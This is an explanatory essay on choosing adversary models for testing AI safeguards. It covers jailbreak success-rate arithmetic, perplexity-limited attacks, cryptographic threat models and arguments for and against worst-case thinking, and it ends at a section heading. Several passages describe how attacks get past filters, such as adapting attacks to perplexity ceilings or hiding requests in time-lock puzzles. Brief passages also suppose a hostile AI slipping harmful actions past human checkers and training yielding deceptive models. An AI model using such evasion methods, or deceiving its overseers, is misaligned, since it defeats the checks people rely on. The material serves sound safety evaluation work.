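# Choosing an adversary model in AI safety: from the typical user to the worst case

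## What an adversary model says, and the four common choices

An adversary model is a stated set of assumptions about an opponent's goal, knowledge, access, skill, budget and number of tries, and about whether they can change their approach after a failure. Computer-security researchers usually call it a threat model. In AI safety, a test result is hard to interpret without one, because the same protection can stop a casual user but fail against a patient expert.

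Most of these tests concern safeguards, the technical or procedural measures that stop an AI model from giving dangerous help or doing harm. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, train them to refuse certain requests, screen incoming prompts with filters, and close the accounts of people who repeatedly ask how to make weapons. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Developers use red teams, people or programs that play the attacker in a test, to find jailbreaks before outsiders do. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, that get past the safeguards.

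That score leaves out uplift and false positives. Uplift is how much a model adds to what someone could do with the other tools available; a jailbreak that produces a page from a public textbook offers very little. A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a defence can trivially make a model safe by having it refuse every request, but this also makes the model useless.

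### What the assumption has to cover

For a language model, a complete adversary model settles seven matters.

- Goal: Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, separate an attacker who needs one specific error from an attacker who is content with any error. With a chatbot, the first might want a working synthesis route and the second any reply that breaks the rules.
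- Knowledge: *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes a range from "white-box", where the attacker fully understands the model and its defences, to "no-box", where they have neither knowledge nor direct access.
- Access: someone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, can retrain it. Someone with a chat window can only type. Some interfaces for programmers lie in between and let the caller write the opening words of the model's reply.
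- Skill: this includes the craft of jailbreaking and also knowledge of the subject, without which an opponent cannot tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one.
- Budget: money, working hours and computing power.
- Number of tries: this deserves its own line because a provider can limit it directly, whatever the opponent can afford.
- Ability to adapt: an adaptive attack is one that somebody designs or adjusts in response to the particular defence. Gilmer and colleagues frame this as a question of who moves first. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train against them. If the defender commits first, the defence has to hold against whatever comes.

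*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a reason to state the adversary model that applies even to researchers with no interest in security: an experiment must be able to contradict a scientific claim. "This filter is robust" doesn't meet that standard, because either nobody can say which attack would count against it or some trivial attack does. An experiment could contradict a more specific claim, such as "This filter stops 95% of these 500 requests when the sender sees only the chat window and sends at most 100 prompts for each." Comparisons between results also depend on the adversary model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on robots and other machines, warns against directly comparing success rates across different adversary models or attack objectives. The same safeguard could easily have a 5% attack success rate when attackers get one try and a 40% rate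 when they get a thousand.

### Four opponents and their formulas

An action a is anything a person might do to a system, from typing one prompt to running a month-long campaign. L(a) is the expected harm that follows, and A is the set of actions the tester permits.

The benign user has no harmful aim, and the tester represents them by the ordinary run of requests:

average loss = E[L(a)], with a drawn at random from ordinary requests

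A bounded-rational opponent has a harmful aim but weighs effort against gain, makes mistakes and may give up. Let G(a) be the gain they expect from an action and C(a) the cost they expect, with quitting worth zero:

loss = L(a\*), where a\* is the action in A, or quitting, with the largest G(a) − C(a)

Both G and C are the opponent's own guesses, and this is how mistakes enter.

A bounded adversary searches for failures as well as a fixed budget B allows:

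loss = the largest L(a) over all a in A that cost no more than B

A worst-case opponent finds any failure that exists:

loss = the largest L(a) over all a in A

The bounded-rational opponent and the bounded adversary both have limits, but the formula for the bounded adversary doesn't include a motive. A red team with $10,000 will spend all of it on unlocking an answer that any library holds, while a bounded-rational opponent with the same budget will go to the library instead. Uplift therefore belongs inside G(a) in the bounded-rational formula. In the other formulas, it counts only if the tester builds it into the definition of harm.

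The last two formulas look almost alike but differ in whether the effort of searching counts. For the bounded adversary, a is an entire search, and every failed attempt counts toward the budget, whereas for the worst-case adversary, a is only the action that works, no matter how much searching it would take to find.

"Worst case" always means worst within A. If A is "any text in a single chat message", a well-trained model behind a good filter might conceivably hold. If A also includes retraining the weights, the same safeguards hardly matter. A can also be too broad to be useful. Rando and colleagues point out that if every input that leads to harmful output counts as an attack, then asking a model to repeat a harmful passage counts too, though it reveals no meaningful new weakness. Gilmer and colleagues ask for an attacker who has real restrictions but could still do damage within them.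 Readers have reason to distrust a claim that a safeguard "withstands the worst case" if it comes without a description of A.

### One filter and four answers

Suppose a filter lets through 1 harmful prompt in 1,000, and that each prompt's fate is independent of the others. Call the chance that a single prompt gets through p, here 0.001. One prompt fails with probability 1 − p. Independence allows multiplication, so n prompts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

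chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression for language models that repeatedly attempt a mathematics problem, and also applies it to repeated jailbreak attempts.

| Opponent | Harmful prompts sent | Chance that one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A stray harmful prompt in ordinary use | 1 | 0.1% |
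| Bounded-rational opponent who quits after 20 failures | 20 | 2.0% |
| Bounded adversary who can afford 3,000 tries | 3,000 | 95.0% |
| Worst-case opponent | the one that works | 100% |

When p is small, an adversary needs about 0.7/p tries for a 50% chance of success and about 3/p tries for a 95% chance, which here means 693 and 3,000 tries. If the filter improves tenfold, so that 1 prompt in 10,000 passes, a bounded adversary with 3,000 tries sees its chance drop from 95% to 26%. The worst-case adversary still succeeds every time, so a tester who reports only the worst case would record no improvement.

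The figure of 20 tries assumes that the opponent doesn't know p exactly. If they did, they would have no reason to quit partway, because each try has the same odds, so if the first is worth making, the thousandth is too. Suppose success is worth 40 times the effort of one try, and the opponent initially guesses that 1 prompt in 20 works. If each failure lowers that estimate in the simplest Bayesian way, to 1 in 21, then 1 in 22 and so on, it reaches 1 in 40 after 20 failures, and another try is no longer worth the effort. This opponent would not have started if they had known the true odds, and might have gone on much longer if they had read online that somebody else got through. Because the stopping point depends on beliefs that a defender can rarely observe, this opponent is the hardest of the four to quantify.

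### Where independence fails

The formula assumes n different attempts, each with the same chance p. Real attempts differ from this in several ways, some of which make the formula's result too high and others too low.

Tries can be copies of one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experimental arm that sent one fixed prompt a hundred times to a model whose settings removed nearly all randomness. The stored responses were genuine, but they amounted to one attempt repeated. If a filter always treats the same text the same way, sending it three thousand copies of a prompt is no more likely to succeed than sending one.

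The value of p also differs from request to request. Suppose half of all harmful requests get through with probability 0.002 per try and the other half never do. A single try still succeeds 0.1% of the time on average, but after 3,000 tries the expected share of requests with a success is about 50%, instead of the 95% expected if p were 0.001 for every request. Schaeffer and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real data. The chance that every attempt would fail fell exponentially with more attempts on each prompt, but only as a power law when averaged over many prompts, because a small fraction of prompts had very low success rates.

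*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula based on that spread. If the per-request chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers between 0 and 1, then for large N the success rate after N tries is roughly 1 − K·N^(−α), where K and α describe the spread. The fitted values apply to one combination of attacker, model, judge and set of requests, and may change if any of these changes. Which attack is stronger can therefore depend on the number of tries, so a comparison has to state that number. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, random changes to letters and capitals did worse than a trained attack program on a single try but better by the fifteenth.

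Estimating p separately for each request, say from 100 tries, and then averaging the results gives an underestimate instead. A request with no success in 100 tries is counted as impossible, though its true chance may be 1 in 500. When Feng and colleagues used this method to predict success after 1,000 tries, it was off by 12 percentage points on average and never too high. Their own estimator was off by 1.7 points. A tester also cannot work backwards from the success rate over many tries to the chance per response. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which looked for at least one success in 100 plain repetitions of each request, cautions that such a figure does not itself estimate that chance.

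If opponents learn from failed attempts what the filter reacts to, p rises with each try and the formula underestimates the danger. The provider can also learn from those attempts and close accounts. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the provider closes an account after each blocked prompt. An opponent with only one account then has about a 9% chance of succeeding before losing it, however many prompts they are willing to send. With 30 accounts, the chance rises back to about 94%, so the main limit is now the number of accounts the opponent can get.

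A provider, unlike a single attacker, faces many different requests, each with its own chance pᵢ of causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines the aggregate risk across n requests as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and distinguishes it from the worst-query risk, which is the largest pᵢ. Aggregate risk matters even if every user is benign. A failure that occurs once in a million requests has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000, but will almost certainly occur in a week that brings ten million.

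### The harmless requests

The 1-in-1,000 figure measures only how often the filter misses a harmful prompt. Suppose the filter also blocks 2% of harmless requests, or 20,000 out of a million. If 100 harmful prompts arrive in the same period, the filter stops nearly all of them, but only about 1 in 200 blocked requests is harmful. A developer can usually lower p by making the filter stricter, but it will then block more harmless requests from people such as nurses, chemistry students and novelists. None of the three formulas for hostile opponents counts these wrongly blocked requests, so whichever one the tester picks, they also need the average over ordinary requests.

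### Origins in cryptography

Cryptographers stated assumptions about their opponents long before chatbots existed. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. One said that a system should not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble, so only the key had to stay secret. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Kerckhoffs's principle sets the adversary's knowledge near its maximum and leaves the rest of the adversary model open. Another of his rules asked for a cipher that was indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically, which assumes an opponent with limited time.

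A later branch of cryptography, secure multiparty computation, lets people who distrust each other compute something together, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing their private inputs. Researchers in this field traditionally chose between two adversary models. A semi-honest party follows the rules but tries to learn extra information from the messages it receives. A malicious party may use any strategy that a computer can carry out in a feasible (polynomial) amount of time, so the worst case is limited here too. Protection against semi-honest parties takes little computation but is weak, while the stronger protection against malicious parties was mostly too slow for practical use in the 2000s.

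*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell) adds a model between semi-honest and malicious, in which a covert party is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught, like a company with a reputation to lose. Its protocols guarantee that honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, the deterrence factor. If a successful cheat gains G, and a cheat who is caught gains nothing and loses P, cheating has a negative expected return once ε·P exceeds (1 − ε)·G. The penalty therefore has to exceed the gain when ε = 1/2, but only a ninth of the gain when ε = 9/10. In the simplest version of the protocol, one party prepares two encrypted copies of the computation and the other opens one at random to check it. This catches a cheat half the time for about twice the work of the semi-honest protocol, and using ten copies raises ε to 9/10.

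The covert adversary is the model most similar to the bounded-rational opponent. Aumann and Lindell first considered promising security only against people who behave covertly, but rejected the idea, partly because it would not have covered someone willing to take even a one-in-a-million risk of detection. Their final definition covers every opponent, including reckless ones, and guarantees only the detection rate. Whether that rate deters anyone is a separate question about people. Developers who expect account bans to discourage misuse could also separate claims about detection from claims about deterrence, since they can measure a detection rate but mostly have to guess at deterrence.

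### The small-perturbation attacker, and how language models lost the boundary

Machine learning's standard adversary came from image recognition. Researchers had found that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture it had classified correctly by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. They then defined an adversary who can only change each pixel by up to a small fixed amount, often 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) based a training method on this adversary. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over typical images, while the 2017 method minimizes the average of the largest loss that any permitted change to each image can cause. The method thus combines a benign user, who supplies an ordinary image, with a worst-case adversary, who makes the most damaging permitted change to it.

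Gilmer and colleagues objected that hardly any real attacker fits this description. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match, for example, wants to get past an automated copyright detector but doesn't need the changes to be invisible. They crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers don't mind. The small-perturbation attacker was still very useful for research. Everybody could test against the same A and compare results, and a computer could search A efficiently. A defence that failed against this attacker had no claim to wider robustness. Even so, Rando and colleagues consider the problem largely unsolved after a decade of work.

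Most of those merits disappear with language models. A tester can describe a small change to a picture with one number, but there is no agreed equivalent for a request, and an attacker has no reason to stay close to any starting text. According to Rando and colleagues, researchers almost always leave the space of attacks unbounded, since any input might produce something harmful. Success is also harder to establish, because judging whether an answer is harmful is more subjective than checking whether a label is wrong. Attackers are now permitted more actions too, including retraining the model. Retraining an image classifier to make errors shows nothing, because ruining a classifier is trivial, but an attacker who retrains a language model until it gives up dangerous information has succeeded even if the model becomes worse at everything else.

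The most awkward loss in moving from image classifiers to language models is an effective automated search for the worst case. With images, automated methods using the classifier's own gradients beat human attackers and reliably found the worst permitted change. Rando and colleagues report that with language models, people working by hand still found worse inputs than the automated methods did. A tester can therefore write down the worst-case formula for a chatbot but cannot compute it. The result of a test is the worst failure that one team found with its budget, and the true maximum is at least that bad.

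*A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, a 2024 workshop talk, proposed a new adversary model that limits the attacker's perplexity and computing effort. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a statistical model of language. It is low for ordinary sentences and high for gibberish, which many automated jailbreaks end in. The paper behind the talk, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* by Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), specifies nearly every item of the adversary model. The attacker sends one message and reads one reply. They may know the model's internals, but they cannot write the start of its answer or remove its safety instructions. Their text must stay under a perplexity ceiling that 99.9% of normal text meets. The researchers calculated this ceiling from how often pairs of tokens (words or pieces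 of words) occur in a trillion tokens of ordinary writing. They count the attacker's effort in elementary arithmetic operations, so the measure does not depend on the hardware used.

The talk reported that even the best attacks, carefully adapted to these limits, struggled to exceed 40% success against safety-trained models. In the 2025 conference version, the strongest adapted attack averaged 82% across ten small open models, compared with 89% without the ceiling. The choice of models may explain part of the difference between the two versions. But the researchers also describe weaker first attempts at adapting that attack, which they improved after talking to its designers. The original, unadapted attack had almost no success against the same ceiling. So the measured success rate against a single safeguard rose from near zero to 82% as the attacker became more skilled and better able to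 adapt.

When the researchers measured perplexity with the target model itself instead of their table of token pairs, the adapted attack succeeded just as often, 62% of the time on a sample of 50 requests, but took about four and a half times as much computation. They think this filter creates false confidence. They are right if the opponent is worst-case, since the attack still succeeds as often. But a bounded-rational opponent, who has to pay for the computation, might well choose another target.

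The new boundary also rests on the assumption that benign users write like the text in the table. A stricter ceiling, which 95% of normal text meets, made it hard for the attack to succeed more than 25% of the time against one Llama 2 model, but it would wrongly reject about 50,000 of every million ordinary requests. When Boreiko and colleagues translated their test requests, even the lenient ceiling rejected 29% of the German versions and 69% of the Finnish ones, compared with 0.3% of the English originals.

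## Deciding how pessimistic the assumption should be

A perplexity filter can stop an attacker who won't use extra computation but fail against one who will. People deciding which of these attackers to plan for are often told that security work should assume the worst. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes six reasons for that advice. (Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) He thinks researchers often confuse these reasons, and he wrote the essay after noticing that he had done so himself.

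### Six reasons to assume the worst

The most familiar reason for a pessimistic assumption is that something is searching for whatever will defeat the defender. In Shlegeris's example, ten clever people check the actions a hostile AI proposes, and the AI will probably come up with a harmful one that all ten miss. A developer faces the same problem with people who hunt for jailbreaks.

Things can also go badly without an opponent if most of the possible outcomes are bad. Some researchers argue that training has more ways to produce a deceptive AI model than a dependably safe one, so it would usually produce a deceptive one even though nothing steers it toward deception. If half of the models that training might produce were safe, it would have a 50% chance of producing a safe one.

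Cryptographers assume the worst because they want a general solution. A method that keeps messages private when an eavesdropper reads every transmission also works when nobody is listening, so its inventor doesn't need to know how common eavesdroppers are.

Another reason is that effort may matter most in bad scenarios. Suppose the chance of success P follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Its slope is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.01 when P is 1% or 99%. A small amount of extra work therefore raises P about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% or 99%. Someone who expects a 5% chance of disaster should work on scenarios worse than they expect, but someone who expects a 95% chance should work on better ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the flat end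 in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue about a company that neglects security. Good advice might cut the odds against the company fivefold, from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1, but the company would still almost certainly fail. The same fivefold improvement would raise another project's chance of success from 15% to 47%.

Small risks can also add up. Shlegeris doesn't expect a terrorist to poison an AI's training data by joining the team that labels it, but he thinks there are probably 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 39%. The last reason, which he credits to his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, is that people plan too optimistically, so a more pessimistic estimate is often more accurate.

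Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, proposed separating the reasons to believe that things will go badly from the reasons to work on the cases in which they do. An active opponent, a mostly bad set of outcomes and a habit of optimistic planning are reasons for the belief. Wanting a general solution and looking for the most useful work are reasons to work on the bad case, even for someone who thinks it unlikely. The accumulation of small risks belongs partly to both groups, since each risk is improbable but their combined probability may not be low.

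When a critic calls a pessimistic assumption far-fetched, whether the objection succeeds depends on why the assumption was made. If it was made because an opponent is searching for failures, the critic has to show that nobody is searching, or that the failures don't exist or are too hard to find. If it was made because most outcomes are thought to be bad, the two sides should argue about the actual proportions. A researcher who wants a general solution can concede that the scenario is unlikely and carry on, unless the assumption makes the problem impossible. The reason also affects what developers can conclude from a test. A red team might study a filter's code because that is the quickest way to find its weaknesses. If the team then breaks the filter in an afternoon, the developer has learned a lot about the filter but little about how often outsiders will break it.

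### Existence and frequency

Suppose a developer finds and removes half of the inputs that make a model misbehave. Ordinary users come across such inputs by chance, so they now run into trouble about half as often. An attacker who searches for them can still use one that remains. The frequency of flaws therefore matters against a random process, but an optimizing opponent can succeed if any flaw exists at all.

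MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Yudkowsky, gives an extreme example of the difference between random inputs and an attacker's. A program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2,400 different inputs, and 10^100 of these make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs per second wouldn't turn up a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might still find one.

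A flaw matters only if an attacker can find it. Every encrypted message can be opened with its key, and cryptographers accept this because nobody can find the key in time. At a billion guesses per second, an attacker would need about 10^22 years to try every 128-bit key. Jailbreak defences have no comparable guarantee. Rando and colleagues found that no existing approach produces a system whose security anyone can quantify in a well-defined way. It is therefore reasonable to assume that somebody may find any jailbreak that exists, though this is an unproven judgement about how hard the search is.

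A search can turn up rare cases even when no attacker is running it. Scott Garrabrant gives an example in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018). Numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceed 4 only about 3 times in 100,000, but the largest of a million draws will almost certainly exceed 4. Similarly, a developer who trains many versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score may pick a version whose score is high because of an error in the test.

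Strong optimization also magnifies small errors in the target. Garrabrant considers random numbers between 0 and 1. If someone draws ten and keeps the one furthest from 0.499, the result is likely to be near 0 or 1, with about equal chances of each. Changing the target to 0.501 hardly affects those chances. But with an enormous number of draws, the number furthest from 0.499 is almost certainly close to 1, and the number furthest from 0.501 is almost certainly close to 0. Garrabrant wants developers to understand their systems as thoroughly as engineers understand steam engines, but he considers certainty an impossibly high standard.

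Shlegeris's own mistake was to worry about training because a dangerous model could exist, even if training would never produce it. Training adjusts a model to score better on examples and is not aimed at causing harm, so the risk depends on how common dangerous models are among those it could produce. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* objects that training can still work against its designers. They want the system to behave as if their security assumptions were true, but training rewards behaviour that fits the facts. If an assumption is false, a learner more capable than its designers may discover this. The objection is a good reason to check assumptions that a capable learner could find to be false. But rewarding behaviour that fits the facts doesn't necessarily lead to harm, so the risk still depends on how often it does.

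### Relying on fewer assumptions

Security professionals use the term "security mindset" for the habit of looking for ways a system could fail. *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) illustrates it with a toy ant farm that came with a card instead of ants. The customer wrote an address on the card, and the company posted a tube of live ants there. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to anyone the customer named.

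Yudkowsky distinguishes "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one, from a deeper habit of removing assumptions. A programmer who fears that somebody will steal a file of passwords can hide the file, encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere. These measures all assume that the attacker won't find the hiding places, and a single bug that lets someone read the whole disk may expose even seven hidden keys. The programmer can instead store only a one-way hash of each password, so that a stolen file does much less damage. The computer can check a password against its hash but can't turn the hash back into the password.

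For language models, the nearest equivalent to the hash is a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. Rando and colleagues describe this as the motivation for research into models that resist retraining, since no prompt can get a bioweapon design out of a model that doesn't know how to make one. It is hard to remove knowledge of bioweapons while keeping closely related biology, and a model may fail to produce a fact that is still in its weights. But a developer who removes the knowledge has to be pessimistic mainly about whether the removal worked, rather than about every possible wording of a request, as they would with a filter.

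### The cryptographer's argument, premise by premise

The case for designing against the strongest opponent, even if nobody expects to meet them, rests on four premises:

1. The designer doesn't know how strong the real opponent will be, or the opponent may grow stronger later.
2. Somebody can find a design that withstands the strongest opponent.
3. Any design that withstands the strongest opponent also withstands every milder one.
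4. The stronger design costs little more than a weaker one would.

Message encryption fits all four well. The designer can't know who will be listening, good ciphers exist, and ordinary computers run them quickly. The argument still holds if there is some doubt about whether a strong enough design exists, because Shlegeris's imaginary cryptographer will either find a method that also works in every easier situation or learn that people need another way to keep eavesdroppers off the line.

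The premise about milder opponents follows mathematically under two conditions. Let A be the set of actions open to the strongest opponent, A′ the set open to a milder one, and L the harm an action causes. Every action in A′ must also be in A, and L must measure the same harm in both cases. Then neither the largest nor the average L over A′ can exceed the largest L over A.

Readers can spot a faulty test when a defence appears to hold up better against a strictly more powerful attacker than against a weaker one, a result Gilmer and colleagues call "hardness inversion". Suppose a report gives a 12% success rate for attackers who can see a model's weights and 20% for attackers who have only a chat window. Those with the weights could have typed the same prompts, so their true rate must be at least 20%, and they scored 12% only because they didn't search well enough.

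Attacks can also help assess the risk of accidental failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* considers a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A test of a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so its results would almost always look the same as those of a system that never fails. If a powerful adversary tries hard to make the system fail and can't, that is strong evidence that it won't fail by chance either. This holds only if the adversary can produce the conditions that would arise by chance and is good at searching for failures. Searching well remains difficult with language models.

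### Where safety against the worst opponent doesn't carry over

A guarantee against the worst case in A does not cover a milder opponent, or bad luck, that can do something outside A. Researchers have often justified work on tiny image changes by warning that someone could subtly alter a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vandal could knock the sign over, and that the wind does this too. A missing sign is not a small change to the pixels, so a car whose classifier withstands every small change could still drive through the junction without stopping. A classifier that resists tiny changes but does worse on ordinary signs may not be an improvement.

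Trouble also arises when A is large enough but L leaves out some of the harm. *MPC with Friends and Foes* (Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky) gives an example from secure multiparty computation. The standard definition of security limits what cheaters can learn, but not what honest participants can learn about one another. In one protocol that meets the definition, once honest participants identify a cheater, they reveal their private inputs, which could include a bank password, to other honest participants.

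Preparing for more cheaters than anyone expects doesn't always protect against a harm that the security definition leaves out, such as private information reaching honest but curious participants. Alon and colleagues showed that some protocols are fully secure against t + 1 cheaters by the standard definition, yet t cheaters can leak private information to an honest participant.

Security against a stronger adversary can fail to imply security against a weaker one if the two definitions use different standards of comparison. Hazay and Lindell (2010), in *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security*, explain that a protocol secure against malicious parties is not automatically secure against semi-honest ones, who follow the rules. Cryptographers call a protocol secure if an attacker can achieve no more in it than in an ideal version run by a trusted referee. The definition for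 malicious parties lets the attacker give the referee a false input, but the traditional definition for semi-honest parties doesn't, so the protocol has to meet a stricter standard against semi-honest attackers. If both definitions let the attacker change its input, security against malicious parties does imply security against semi-honest ones.

For an AI safeguard, the most important omission from L is usually the harmless requests that the safeguard blocks, so a model that refuses everything can pass. L can also omit accidents. If a coding agent misunderstands an instruction and deletes a customer's files, a test that counts only dangerous answers obtained by attackers would not record the damage, however strong the attackers were. The tester has to add wrongly blocked requests and accidental damage to L, or measure them separately.

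### The case against assuming the worst

A safeguard that withstands every attacker may not exist. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are language models that no prompt filter with less computing power than the model can protect on its own. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of computing time to solve. An attacker can hide a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. The model in the proof may behave in contrived ways, so the theorem doesn't show that every commercial filter must fail. It also doesn't rule out protecting a model with a combination of filtering, training and account bans. But it is a reason to doubt any promise that a filter with less computing power than the model will stop every harmful prompt.

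The practical record is not encouraging either. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, the 2026 conference version of a paper by Rando and colleagues, argues that worst-case robustness has barely improved, though newer models may be harder to attack on average. The paper also considers whether several imperfect layers of protection might be enough. It accepts that these layers have clearly protected users, but argues that the systems' complexity and secrecy prevent the rigorous tests needed to measure how much.

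*AgentCrypt* (2025), which proposes cryptographic protection for AI agents that handle private data, sets a stricter standard. It counts any score below 100% on a set of known attacks as a failure, because a known attack then works at least some of the time. Applied to every chatbot, this standard would reject nearly all safeguards and give a developer no way to choose among them. It makes more sense for the medical and financial uses that the paper considers. The paper also shows how a worst-case guarantee can be possible for a narrower problem. It assumes that an adversary controls the randomness with which the model picks each word, and puts the protection in a wrapper outside the model. The wrapper has to keep data private whatever the model writes, so nobody needs to prove that the model itself will act safely.

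Worst-case research can also crowd out other work. *How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at a 2025 machine-learning workshop, accepted that advanced automated attacks have a place but argued that they had taken over too much of the literature. It criticized researchers for mostly ignoring attackers who converse with the model over several messages, although such attackers are very common. It also questioned the attack success rates. Newer models often respond without a judgmental refusal, and a badly specified benchmark can count such a response as a successful attack even if it breaks no current safety policy.

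The complaint about conversations is an objection to a badly chosen A. An attacker who can use advanced mathematics but send only one message is stronger than a typical user in one respect and weaker in another, so "worst case" is a misleading name for them. Allowing conversations would make the test more pessimistic and more realistic. The complaint about irrelevant harms is harder to answer by adding attackers. Rando and colleagues suggest that papers state whether they study a real security weakness or a simplified scientific problem, and that readers judge them accordingly. Researchers could then study artificial attacks without readers mistaking them for forecasts.

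Caution also has drawbacks. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, Schneier (2010) complains that people who imagine the worst outcome and act as if it were certain consider only half of the cost-benefit equation. He says they also substitute imagination for knowledge and demand that anyone who proposes an action prove disaster impossible. His strongest objection is that worst-case thinking can support either side of a decision. A nuclear plant might melt down, but without it the country might run out of power. Similarly, a chatbot's answer about drug doses might help a poisoner, but its refusal might leave a nurse without a warning that a patient needs. A developer who considers only the poisoner will always choose refusal.

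This is consistent with Schneier's praise of the security mindset. It is useful to notice that a company will mail ants to strangers, but it would be silly to ban ant farms because of it. His argument is weaker where attackers can easily retry. He was writing largely about terrorism, where each attack is difficult and rare. A jailbreak attempt may take a few seconds, so an outcome that is very unlikely on any one try can become likely over a month.

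Robust design also takes time. The fictional security expert in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* estimates that a cautious project in new territory will need at least two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less. She adds that OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, can't do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does. These are estimates, not measurements, but they suggest that robust design delays projects and limits their features. She accepts that fixing bugs as they appear is the better use of resources for software that is offline, has too few users for one to turn hostile, handles no money or valuable data, and can't injure anyone.

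### Two defences compared

Suppose a developer has to choose between two defences. Defence A lets through 1% of harmful attempts, whatever happens. Defence B lets through only 0.01%, unless somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, one reusable technique that unlocks most harmful requests in a domain. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that this prompt unlocks everything. If q is the chance that the prompt is public when an attempt arrives, B's average failure rate is

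q × 100% + (1 − q) × 0.01%

B's overall failure rate equals A's 1% when q, the chance of publication, is 0.99%. Above that, B is worse, even though it fails a hundred times less often in an ordinary test. A worst-case test of a single attempt reverses the ordinary test's ranking, with A failing 1% of the time and B 100%. Choosing between A and B therefore requires an estimate of q, whichever test is used.

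The developer can influence q. Suppose there is a 20% chance each month that somebody publishes such a prompt, and the developer blocks it after a day and a half, which is 5% of a month. If attempts arrive evenly, q is 20% × 5%, or 1%, and the two defences are about equal. Attempts may surge as soon as the prompt appears, which would raise q. A test of 10,000 ordinary harmful prompts would produce about one failure of B and provide almost no information about q. A red team that spends weeks looking for a universal jailbreak would provide more information about q.

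The threshold also depends on what counts as a loss. If an opponent needs only one success and can make several independent attempts, A loses its advantage quickly:

| Attempts | Chance that A fails at least once | Same for B, if the prompt stays secret | B is worse if the chance of publication exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1.0% | 63.0% |
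| 1,000 | 99.996% | 9.5% | 99.995% |

A gives almost no protection against someone who will try a thousand times, so B is the better choice even if publication is very likely. If harm instead grows in proportion to the number of dangerous answers, the threshold for q stays at about 1% however many attempts people make. With 10,000 attempts a month, A gives about 100 dangerous answers every month. B gives about one in most months, but 10,000 in a month when the prompt is public throughout. A company that can handle 100 incidents but would not survive 10,000 should prefer A even when q is somewhat below 1%.

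### Questions for choosing an opponent

- Is anything selecting for failure? This could be a hostile person, but also a developer's own habit of releasing whichever version scores best. If nothing is, a large sample of ordinary use is the right basis for an estimate, and a worst-case result will exaggerate the danger.
- Does one success suffice? Someone who wants a working design for a weapon may need a single good answer, so the tester should report the chance of at least one success. A spammer needs thousands of messages, and the average rate is then more informative.
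- Is the harm reversible? A company can apologize for an offensive reply and refund a mistaken purchase, but it can't take back instructions for making a pathogen. Irreversible harm leaves no chance to learn from the first failure, so the search for flaws has to come before release.
- Can attackers retry or share? A provider can limit retries by closing accounts. It can't recall a prompt from a public forum, where one skilled person's discovery gives thousands of unskilled people the same ability. If sharing is easy, the tester should assume the skill of the best attacker likely to publish, not that of the typical user.
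- What does caution cost? Suppose a stricter filter would prevent one harmful success a year but block two million harmless requests. That may be a good trade if the success could help start an epidemic, and a very poor one if it would only teach somebody to pick a lock.

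## How AI companies describe the opponent and defend the choice

Whoever answers those questions has to write the answers down, so that testers know which adversary to imitate and outsiders can dispute the choice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps for testing safeguards against misuse, the first of which is to state what the safeguards must achieve.

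### From a rule to a requirement

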